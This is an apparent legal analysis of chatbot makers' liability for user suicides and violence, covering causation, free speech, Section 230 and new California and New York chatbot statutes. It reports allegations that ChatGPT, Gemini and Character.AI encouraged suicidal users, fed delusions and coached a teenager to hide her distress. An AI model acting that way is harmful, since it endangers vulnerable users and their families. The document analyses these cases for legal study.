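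The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user who developed a diagnosed psychosis could therefore claim without a physical injury, but ordinary distress would not be enough. Some American courts are much stricter. In December 2025, a federal court dismissed gambling addiction claims in *De Leon v. DraftKings* because, as Arnold & Porter explains, New York law requires physical injury for product liability.

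The directive will also make it easier for European claimants to obtain evidence. Many European countries have nothing as broad as American discovery, so a family might never see a company's flags or safety tests. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

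The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not help the families of people who have already died. The 1985 rules still govern earlier products. The date is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a toaster because the chatbot's maker keeps changing it. The directive treats a substantially modified product as essentially new when setting the time limit for claims, which suggests that a major new model released in 2027 would fall under the new rules even if it kept an old name. A small change to an existing model's instructions probably would not bring that model under them.

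## Defences based on causation, free speech and platform immunity

A company that treated its user carelessly can still win with a good defence. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists the defences OpenAI raised against the Raine family's complaint, including lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued free speech first. A user's disclosure of vulnerability can help either side on causation, but it has less effect on the free speech defence and almost none on immunity.

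### What would have happened otherwise

A plaintiff normally has to show the jury that reasonable care by the company would have prevented her injury. Showing that she would have been unharmed if the chatbot did not exist is not enough. In the epilepsy case, reasonable care might have meant a one-sentence warning above the animation. If the woman had clicked past three such warnings the week before, the company could argue that she would have ignored a fourth.

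The comparison is much harder after a suicide. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every 1,000 users in a certain condition die when a chatbot carries on as before, and six die when it responds carefully. Carrying on as before then causes four of the ten deaths. But the chance that it caused any one of those deaths is only 40%, and a plaintiff has to show that her claims are more likely true than not. With no other evidence, all ten families would lose. Statistics alone would be enough only if the company's carelessness more than doubled the risk.

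California courts have been strict about causation in medical cases. Ayanian cites *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), in which a man sued over a delay in diagnosing his wife's cancer. The California Court of Appeal held that he could not recover for her death unless she would probably have survived with proper treatment.

A family can use a user's messages, as well as statistics, to show that an interruption might have worked for that user. Adam Raine allegedly told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would stop him. A jury could infer that he was more likely than most people in his condition to accept an interruption. If another user had written that nothing anyone said would change his mind, that message would help the company. Either inference could be drawn even if no employee had read the message, because the message is evidence about the user, not about the company's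 knowledge.

Lawyers in the coordinated California proceeding expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Each plaintiff will have to prove causation separately.

### Suicide as a superseding cause

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own choice, even where a defendant's carelessness contributed to it. On this view, a voluntary suicide is a superseding cause, which breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the death.

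The California Court of Appeal set out exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). The defendants had allegedly threatened and humiliated a man in front of his friends, relatives and business associates until he became ill and killed himself. The court held that someone who intends to cause serious distress can be liable for a resulting suicide if the conduct was a substantial factor in it. Under the court's stricter test for negligence, a defendant is liable if he caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself.

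Families who rely on *Tate* will usually have to prove an uncontrollable impulse, because it would be hard to prove that OpenAI or Google wanted to distress its users. Jonathan Gavalas's father seems best placed to do this. He says that his son had no history of mental illness and that Gemini drew him into a delusion within weeks. Adam Raine's case fits less well because he had been anxious for months and had named a date in advance, which looks more like a plan than an impulse, although a plan does not prove that he could have abandoned it. The company's knowledge makes no difference to this part of *Tate*, which concerns the user's state of mind and what caused it.

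Knowledge matters more to another exception, which applies to defendants who had a duty to prevent the suicide. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), London police knew that a prisoner, Martin Lynch, was a suicide risk. They carelessly left him with the means to kill himself, and he did. The police argued that he was of sound mind and that his deliberate act had caused his death. The House of Lords rejected this argument because a duty to guard against an act would be worthless if the act always excused the defendant.

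American courts accept a broader version of the same idea. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone else's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act made the defendant's conduct careless. If a man says he intends to kill himself and ChatGPT encourages him, the encouragement is careless because he might act on it, so it would be odd to call his suicide a superseding cause. OpenAI can reply that *Tate* dealt with suicide specifically and that *Reeves* involved a man in a cell. That reply is stronger against a family's claim that OpenAI failed to summon help than against a claim that ChatGPT made matters worse.

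A user's crime generally does not excuse a careless defendant who should have foreseen it. Law360 reports that OpenAI argues in the Florida State University litigation that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument could therefore help OpenAI on causation as well as on duty.

### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 (Bloomberg report, reproduced in Carrier Management, 2025). It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to OpenAI, Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he first used it, and ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that in his last weeks he had told ChatGPT that he kept reaching out to people around him, who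 ignored him.

OpenAI apparently learned about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts from the same conversations that his parents say should have alerted it. The company can rely on these chats without contradicting itself, because its lawyers read them after he died and perhaps nobody there had read them before. But if Adam described his history plainly enough for OpenAI to rely on it in court, the company will struggle to argue that its software could not have recognised that he was at risk.

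The same disclosure strengthens the parents' case on breach and weakens it on causation. An illustrative calculation shows how:

| Illustrative figures per 100,000 users | No history of suicidal thoughts | Disclosed history |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the chatbot responds carefully | 1 | 1,000 |
| Deaths if it carries on as before | 10 | 1,500 |
| Extra deaths from carrying on as before | 9 | 500 |
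| Chance that carrying on caused a particular death | 90% | 33% |

Carrying on as before does far more harm to users who have disclosed a history than to other users, so the company has a much stronger reason to take care with them. Yet on the statistics alone, the family of a user who had disclosed a history would lose, because most of the users in that group who died would have died anyway, while a family from the other group would win. The causation rule alone would therefore protect a company most where its carelessness did the most harm.

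Courts could soften this result. Massachusetts, for example, lets a patient's family recover for a lost chance of survival when a doctor was careless, even if the patient would probably have died anyway. Under that approach, each family in the table's right-hand column could recover about a third of its loss. *Bromme* is an obstacle to this approach in California, so the Raines will need evidence about Adam himself, such as what he wrote about the sign.

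The 100 referrals are also evidence on causation. If a hundred did not persuade Adam to get help, one more probably would not have. That is a good answer to the complaint that ChatGPT mentioned crisis lines too rarely, but not to the complaint that it encouraged him between referrals. Some of the referrals were to people he trusted, and he allegedly told ChatGPT that such people were ignoring him. A friend who heard this would try something else. If OpenAI's account is right, it helps to show both that other people failed Adam and that his messages contained signs that ChatGPT's usual advice was not working.

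OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. According to International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine*, these prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and anyone from using it to discuss suicide or self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI blamed the boy's "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the service, among other kinds of misuse.

In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's knowledge badly weakens this argument, because a company can hardly call a use unforeseeable when it has built software to detect it. That software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and OpenAI had also written instructions for the model on responding to users who raise the subject. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, complained that OpenAI was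 blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The argument about safeguards is better, at least if Adam disguised his purpose, though a disguise conceals much less after months of plain disclosures.

The transcripts should settle some of this. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the company filed them under seal. The company added in December that the Raines had chosen to keep only selected portions sealed.

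### Comparative fault and California's AB 316

If the jury finds that several people were to blame, it can divide responsibility among them. California has reduced damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault since 1975, and its Supreme Court extended the rule to strict product liability in 1978. A plaintiff who is 70% to blame for a $10 million loss can therefore still recover $3 million. In Florida, since 2023, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame for her own injury generally cannot recover damages for negligence.

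A company that knew a user was ill will find it harder to blame him for the symptoms. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a psychiatric patient in New Jersey injured herself while trying to escape from a hospital room. The state's supreme court refused to let the jury reduce her damages, because the staff had a duty to protect her from her self-destructive acts. In *Reeves*, by contrast, the House of Lords halved the damages because Lynch was partly responsible for his suicide, even though the police had a duty to prevent it.

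*Cowan* seems fairer for people who could not control their actions, and *Reeves* for people who could. Neither case involved a chatbot, and a company with no duty to protect users from themselves has a stronger argument for dividing the blame. Courts compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age and experience, so a jury would probably assign less blame to Adam than to an adult who did the same.

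OpenAI could also argue that people who ignored Adam were partly at fault. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of compensation for non-economic losses, such as the loss of a child's love and company. This compensation can make up most of the award when a teenager dies, so even if the jury found OpenAI liable, the company could owe much less by persuading jurors that others were mostly to blame.

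California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that ChatGPT acted autonomously when it encouraged a user.

The statute still lets companies offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could argue, for instance, that nobody could have foreseen a particular failure. The company's knowledge of the user does not affect whether the bar applies, and the statute does not settle whether a company knows what only its software has processed. The statute may also not cover older cases, because California courts presume that new statutes do not apply to past events. Adam died eight months before this one took effect, but the plaintiffs could argue that it only regulates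 what defendants may say at a later trial.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. It also applies to private lawsuits, because an award of damages can silence a speaker as effectively as a fine. Character.AI argued in its motion to dismiss *Garcia* that the amendment bars liability for "allegedly harmful speech, including speech allegedly resulting in suicide" (quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). The company compared Garcia's suit to unsuccessful suits that families had brought over songs, films and video games.

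*McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988) concerned a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. His parents alleged that the defendants should have known that emotionally unstable listeners were especially susceptible to the music. The California Court of Appeal held that the First Amendment barred the suit, reasoning that the law could not require performers to restrict their art for everyone because it might harm troubled listeners.

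Under *McCollum*, general knowledge that some listeners are vulnerable does not defeat a free speech defence. Knowing that a particular user is suicidal is different, because a chatbot writes each reply for one user, whereas Osbourne could not sing a different version of a song to a listener he knew to be suicidal. A chatbot can stop encouraging a man who has just said he wants to die and still discuss suicide with novelists and nurses. Much of the court's reason for protecting Osbourne therefore does not apply once a user has made such a disclosure.

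A provider's knowledge that a user is vulnerable does not entirely remove the free speech defence. A woman with bipolar disorder has as much right as anyone else to read about medication, and it would be troubling if she lost access to information by mentioning her diagnosis. A rule against encouraging a suicidal person to end their life is much easier to defend than a rule against giving medical information to people who are ill.

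In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss *Garcia* on free speech grounds. She accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But Brittain reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* that, in her view, the defendants had not explained why text assembled by a language model should count as speech. The free speech group FIRE quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage.

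Some accounts overstate this ruling. The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) suggests a final decision, while Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately calls it a "punt". If the case had not settled, the defendants could have raised the free speech argument again.

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) nevertheless objected to the ruling. It argued that the question of whether chatbot output is speech has profound implications because people now rely on AI to communicate and find information. This worry is reasonable, since a state might be able to forbid chatbots to criticise its governor if their output were not speech. However, speech law usually assumes a speaker who intends to convey a message, and nobody at Character.AI chose the words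 that Sewell Setzer read. A court could avoid both problems by protecting users' right to receive information from a chatbot while holding the company responsible for a design that endangers them.

The Florida State University litigation may produce a clearer answer. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting there, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to PBS, her suit alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the area near the student union was busiest. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder. OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the suit, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

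A free speech defence is fairly strong against a complaint that ChatGPT gave out the busiest times on campus, which a student newspaper could print. It is weaker against Joshi's allegations that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions and had no proper way to alert a person to a dangerous conversation. The alert allegation concerns the system's design, and OpenAI could add an alert without changing what ChatGPT tells its users.

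### The state of mind that speech law requires

If a chatbot's output is speech, a plaintiff may have to prove more than carelessness. The requirement depends on the kind of speech:

- Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a speaker is liable for advocating a crime only if he intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.
- Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a state cannot punish a threat unless the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see it as threatening violence.
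- A public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it.
- A private person who sues for defamation can usually succeed by proving that the speaker was careless about the truth.

*Brandenburg* is the hardest test for chatbot plaintiffs to satisfy, and the court in *McCollum* applied a version of it to suicide. The test requires intent, and a company that knows a user is suicidal does not thereby intend his death. If courts applied *Brandenburg* to everything a chatbot writes, a company might not be liable even if an employee had read the whole conversation. Companies could also benefit because a program has no intentions that the law recognises, so its output could never meet the intent requirement.

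Knowledge matters much more if conscious disregard of a risk is enough for liability. Courts have sometimes accepted less than intention when one person pressured another to die by suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had urged her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. The prosecution had to prove only wanton or reckless conduct, and her knowledge of his vulnerability mattered. The Minnesota Supreme Court gave speech more protection in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which concerned a man who posed online as a suicidal nurse. It held that a state may punish someone for assisting a suicide, even with words alone, but not for encouraging or advising it.

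The best evidence for a plaintiff who relies on *Carter* would be that an employee saw the danger and did not change the chatbot. An unread flag would help less, because people cannot consciously disregard a message they have not seen. According to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, four of the twelve original coordinated suits, including the Shamblins', rely on California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Whatever the First Amendment requires, those plaintiffs may have to prove intention, which is harder than proving conscious disregard.

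A publisher can also be liable for deliberately helping with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book. The federal appeals court let the suit proceed but suggested that merely foreseeing misuse would not be enough for a book sold to the public. OpenAI would not make such a concession about ChatGPT. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could reply that OpenAI differs from a publisher selling a book to strangers because its staff had reviewed this particular user's account.

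Defamation suits show that courts can apply these rules to chatbots without first deciding what kind of thing a chatbot is. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT made about a radio host. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains that the court found OpenAI had not been careless, based on ChatGPT's disclaimers and OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors.

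In July 2026, by contrast, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false accusations by Google's chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams thought ordinary defamation precedents were enough at that stage. Under those precedents, a company that has been told about a specific falsehood will find it harder to plead ignorance if its chatbot repeats it. Courts could treat a user's disclosure of suicidal intent similarly, though a company can check an accusation against public records more easily than it can check a user's state of mind.

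### Section 230 and notice

The main provision of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. Fortune (2025) compares online services to a telephone company, which is not liable for what its customers tell each other.

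In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first major appeal about Section 230, a federal appeals court held that the statute barred Kenneth Zeran's suit against America Online (AOL) even though he had told the company about the harmful posts. In 1995, an anonymous AOL user had advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared.

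The court had practical reasons for making notice irrelevant. If a complaint created liability, a service would have to investigate an enormous number of posts or delete whatever anyone complained about, which would let people silence others by complaining. A service that looked for harmful posts would also acquire knowledge that plaintiffs could use against it. The Supreme Court of California adopted the same reading in 2006, so that reading binds the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

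A company's knowledge matters less under Section 230 than under any other defence. The flags, the account reviews and even Doe's notice to OpenAI would usually make no difference to a claim based on ChatGPT's replies if Section 230 covered those replies.

The immunity has limits even for ordinary websites. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men used a modelling website to find women, lured them to fake auditions, and drugged and raped them. One of the women sued the site's owner for failing to warn her, alleging that it already knew about the men. The federal appeals court for California and other western states allowed the claim to proceed because a warning would not have required the owner to act as a publisher. The woman was not asking it to remove or edit users' posts, and it had allegedly learned of the men from an outside source, not by monitoring the site. The court did not decide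 whether the owner had a duty to warn.

*Internet Brands* and *Zeran* can be reconciled, because knowing that someone has posted a lie is different from knowing that someone is looking for victims. The stalking victim in the Doe case against OpenAI is in some ways like the plaintiff in *Internet Brands*, a model, since OpenAI allegedly knew that a particular user was dangerous. Like the model, she still has to establish a duty. Where OpenAI learned of a danger only from users' chats, it could try to distinguish *Internet Brands*, but that would matter only if Section 230 covered the claim at all.

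### Whose words a model writes

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for someone else's content, and its definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Joshi's complaint relies on this definition. As Rinkerman explains, Joshi argues that OpenAI helps create what ChatGPT writes and does not just passively store other people's information.

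OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 in *Raine*. Its best argument is probably that a model assembles its replies from what it learned from other people's writing and from what the user types. When a user asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling in his letter, most of the result is indeed his. But a novelist also learns to write from other people's books, and nobody would credit her novel to those writers. When a user discloses that he feels hopeless and ChatGPT replies that his family would be happier without him, the system provided the encouragement. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner similarly thinks that Section 230 fits generative AI less well than it fits social media.

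Two rulings from 24 March 2026 support this distinction. Both concerned fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and produced images (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to apply Section 230. He considered the new language "still the creation of Meta", even though the scammers had inspired it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and he dismissed their claims under Section 230.

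Meta had argued that software, not a person, reviewed its advertisements. Judge Seeborg replied that having "tasked some software program with doing the first pass" did not let Meta claim ignorance. Chatbot plaintiffs will certainly quote this, since OpenAI and Google also use software to check for danger. Goldman complains that the judge did not examine when a machine knows something or whether automated review amounts to wilful blindness. He is right that the remark is not much of an argument, but it is more persuasive as a point about carelessness, because a company that replaces its reviewers with software is responsible for how well the software works.

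In June, Judge Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a federal securities statute, because if Meta had helped to write the lies, the suit was really about false statements that had led people to buy shares. Chatbot plaintiffs do not face that statute, but their arguments against immunity can also help the defendant. The more clearly ChatGPT's words belong to OpenAI, the weaker its claim to immunity, but the easier it becomes for OpenAI to argue that the words are its own protected speech. OpenAI also has a problem if it claims that the same reply is both someone else's content and its own expression. A federal appeals court relied on this tension in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), reasoning against TikTok that if a feed chosen by an algorithm is the platform's own expression, Section 230 does not protect it.

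Companies can use AI in some ways without losing their immunity. The law firm Crowell contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same federal court held that a website kept its protection when it used AI to moderate users' posts. Character.AI's position was more complicated than OpenAI's, because its users could write the characters' descriptions. A user who designs a cruel character has provided some of the content, but the model still writes the character's replies.

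Plaintiffs can also avoid the question of platform immunity by complaining about design. In 2026, Massachusetts's highest court unanimously let the state sue Meta over features that allegedly exploited children's vulnerabilities and over the company's own statements about safety, according to *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026). Quinn Emanuel found in April 2026 that courts had mostly decided early cases about conversational AI under ordinary tort principles, without discussing Section 230. The Raines' complaint that high self-harm scores did not change ChatGPT's behaviour is also about design, because only OpenAI controlled whether the software that produced the scores was connected to the software that wrote the replies.

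*Bouck* is a trial judge's ruling and binds no other court, but Judge Seeborg, who decided it, is also hearing the federal case about a ChatGPT user who killed his mother and himself. He refused to pause that case in favour of the California proceeding. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks the defendants knew about. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could endanger suicidal users without knowing that it could lead a user to attack someone else.

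## What chatbot statutes require companies to detect

Several American states now have statutes that specify in advance what chatbot companies must look for, whereas courts decide what a company should have known about a user only after someone gets hurt. JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, reports in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and that governors had signed 16 by the end of July.

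These laws differ in what triggers a company's duty:

- Some duties begin when the company knows a fact. California's first chatbot law gives extra protection to a user "that the operator knows is a minor".
- Other duties begin when the company knows or has reason to know, which is close to constructive knowledge. Many states protect minors on this basis, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*.
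- Some duties apply whatever the company knows. New York makes companies look for signs of suicidal thinking, and California's second law makes them either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

The California and New York laws deal mainly with whether a user is a child or suicidal. An adult who tells a chatbot that she has epilepsy gets almost no protection from them and has to rely on negligence and product liability law.

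### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, video game characters that cannot discuss subjects like mental health, and simple voice assistants.

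The definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it, so it probably covers ChatGPT. In *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection takes the view that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots.

Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The user's message triggers this duty even if no employee reads it, so the company cannot avoid the duty by arguing that it didn't know about a message only its software had processed. To refer these users, the company needs software that detects when they express suicidal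 thoughts.

The law does not specify what happens when a company's protocol misses a user. Suppose a chatbot gives a crisis number to 95 of every 100 users who express suicidal thoughts, and one of the other five is injured. He would argue that the law entitled him to a referral, while the company would argue that it only had to maintain a protocol, and did. The wording can support either reading, but the company's argument gets weaker the more often its protocol fails.

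If a company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to tell her that she is talking to AI, remind her at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling her to engage in sexual conduct. A court could read "knows" as strictly as the U.S. Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" in *Sulyma*. A company could then argue that it owes no break reminders to a girl who has told the chatbot she is 13, because no employee is aware that she said so.

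From July 2027, companies must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thinking, using "evidence-based methods" to measure it. The reports may not identify users, and the office will publish the data. A company that reported 400,000 referrals in a year would struggle to convince a jury that it did not foresee suicidal users. A very low figure could also count against a company. If it issues a tenth as many referrals per user as its rivals, either far fewer of its users are suicidal or its software is failing to detect many who are.

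Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages. Damages are the greater of the plaintiff's actual loss and $1,000 per violation. The minimum matters little to a bereaved family, whose loss is far larger, but it could help a user whose injury is hard to value. The statute does not specify how to count violations. A user who expressed suicidal thoughts 50 times without receiving a referral could claim $50,000 if each missing referral is a violation, but might get only $1,000 if the violation is the lack of a protocol.

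### Adam's Law

In September 2026, California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the three duties towards known minors and instead requires a company to either determine a user's age or apply the main protections for children to everyone. Eichen and Leong explain that operating systems and app stores will pass each user's age bracket to the apps she opens. California law treats a developer that receives this signal as having actual knowledge of her age range.

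For this one fact, the legislature has decided that a company knows what only its software has processed. It could make the same rule for other signals, such as a self-harm score above a certain level. But a score is an estimate of someone's state of mind, and the false alarms discussed earlier are a good reason to hesitate before treating it as knowledge.

The law requires a company that lets children use its chatbot to have a suicide crisis protocol that refers them to help. The company has a further duty only if it "determines" that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to himself. It must then either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The crisis line is enough under the statute, although Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents.

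"Determines" is a harder standard to meet than "knows". A reviewer could read everything a boy has written and still not have concluded that the threat is imminent. The law also doesn't specify whether software can make the determination. A family could argue that a self-harm score of 95% counts as a determination, while the company would say it has determined nothing until a person has looked at the case.

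Other parts of the law do not depend on any such conclusion. From July 2027, a company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a safety concern. The duty concerning discouragement closely matches the Raines' allegation about the sign that Adam wanted to leave in his room. Companies must also give outsiders a way to report a risk to a child. They must switch off memory between conversations by default, but may still use information needed for the child's safety. The law therefore allows a chatbot to retain the information that a child was suicidal last week, but does not clearly require it to.

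A child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages, including for serious emotional distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

The law takes effect in January 2027, but most of its protections for children don't begin until July. The repeal of the three older duties is not delayed, so the text seems to leave children without either set of protections for six months.

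### New York's duty to look

New York's *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) forbids companies to provide an AI companion unless it has a protocol to make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. The law has been in force since 5 November 2025.

New York's statute requires companies to look for suicidal users. A company with no detection software breaks the law even if it doesn't know that any of its users are suicidal. In an ordinary negligence case, by contrast, the plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have looked.

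The section sets no standard of accuracy for detection. A program that searches for the word "suicide" will flag a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet* and miss a man who writes that his family will soon be rid of him. That still seems too crude to count as a reasonable effort when better software is available. JCOTS mentions "reasonable efforts" among the terms in chatbot laws that critics find unclear, and notes that there is often no technical agency to clarify them.

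According to *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani), the state's law covers systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, which would ruin many start-ups but hardly affect Google. The law may also reach fewer general-purpose chatbots than California's. A Californian trade association thinks its state's definition of a companion chatbot is too broad and has asked legislators to adopt New York's instead.

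### AB 1988 and the "credible crisis expression"

The California bill AB 1988 would have gone further by requiring a person to read some conversations. The version in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) defines a "credible crisis expression" as a user's statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. The company would have to identify these statements through "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone", so an ambiguous remark would be more likely to qualify if the user had already described a suicide attempt.

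The company would have to monitor conversations for such statements and respond in two steps:

1. After the first, the chatbot would warn the user, encourage him to seek human support and give him details of a crisis line.
2. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop conversing until a human moderator had read the statements in context, decided what to do and recorded the reasons.

The second step would have changed many of the arguments about what a company knew. Once a moderator has read a suicidal user's messages and written down her reasons for restoring his access, the company cannot claim that nobody knew he was at risk. The bill also covered threats to other people. It would have required companies to publish a policy on matters such as when they notify the authorities, but would not have required them to notify anyone.

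Its weakness is the pause, which an earlier version limited to 20 minutes. The amended version sets no deadline for the moderator, so a man in crisis at two in the morning could lose the only thing he is talking to until the office opens. The novelist who triggers the software every evening would also be locked out for much of the month, although a moderator who recognised the pattern could let her back in.

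The bill appears to have died in the California Senate. The Assembly passed it, but three Senate committee hearings, including one listed as final, were cancelled in June 2026 at its author's request. It had not passed by 3 July, and any bill not passed by the end of the two-year session at the end of August would have lapsed.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a chatbot law. JCOTS lists four bills that were pending in August 2026:

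| Bill | What it would do | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban minors from AI companions and require age checks | Introduced |
| CHATBOT Act | Ban advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence | Introduced |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Require crisis referral policies and break reminders for minors | Introduced |
| KIDS Act | Require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and break reminders | Passed by the House |

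None of these, as JCOTS summarises them, would create a general duty of care. The AI LEAD Act comes closer because it would give people injured by AI systems a federal claim. The SAFE BOTs Act could even reduce users' current protection, since it would stop states from legislating on the same matters.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026) urges Congress to make chatbot companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. The advocacy group points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test for such harm. A duty based on foreseeability would not depend on what a company knew about a particular child, but the proposed duty would not cover adults like Zane Shamblin or Jonathan Gavalas.

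Politics may help explain why so many proposals concern children. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety.

### Emma v. Google

One of the first suits to rely on SB 243 concerns a 13-year-old girl. *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers at EdTech Law Center, says she began using Google Search's AI Mode, which runs on Gemini, on her school laptop in December 2025. She had no history of mental illness. By March, she was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with it and had become convinced she had several severe psychological disorders. Her lawyers allege that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

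The school's monitoring software, supplied by another company, raised the alarm. It was set up wrongly and still sent alerts to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier. The counsellor contacted Emma's parents. Her mother, who was out that evening, logged in to the school account and watched Emma writing a suicide note, and Emma's father stepped in. The complaint, filed on 4 November 2026, says that Google never alerted the school or the parents.

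This contrast is good evidence that software could detect the danger. Google would struggle to argue that nobody could have recognised a crisis when another company's program apparently did so on the same account. Google could reply that schools install monitoring software to raise alarms, and that a program which alerts someone at every dark remark will sometimes be right. Her lawyers will need the alert records to show how often the program raised false alarms.

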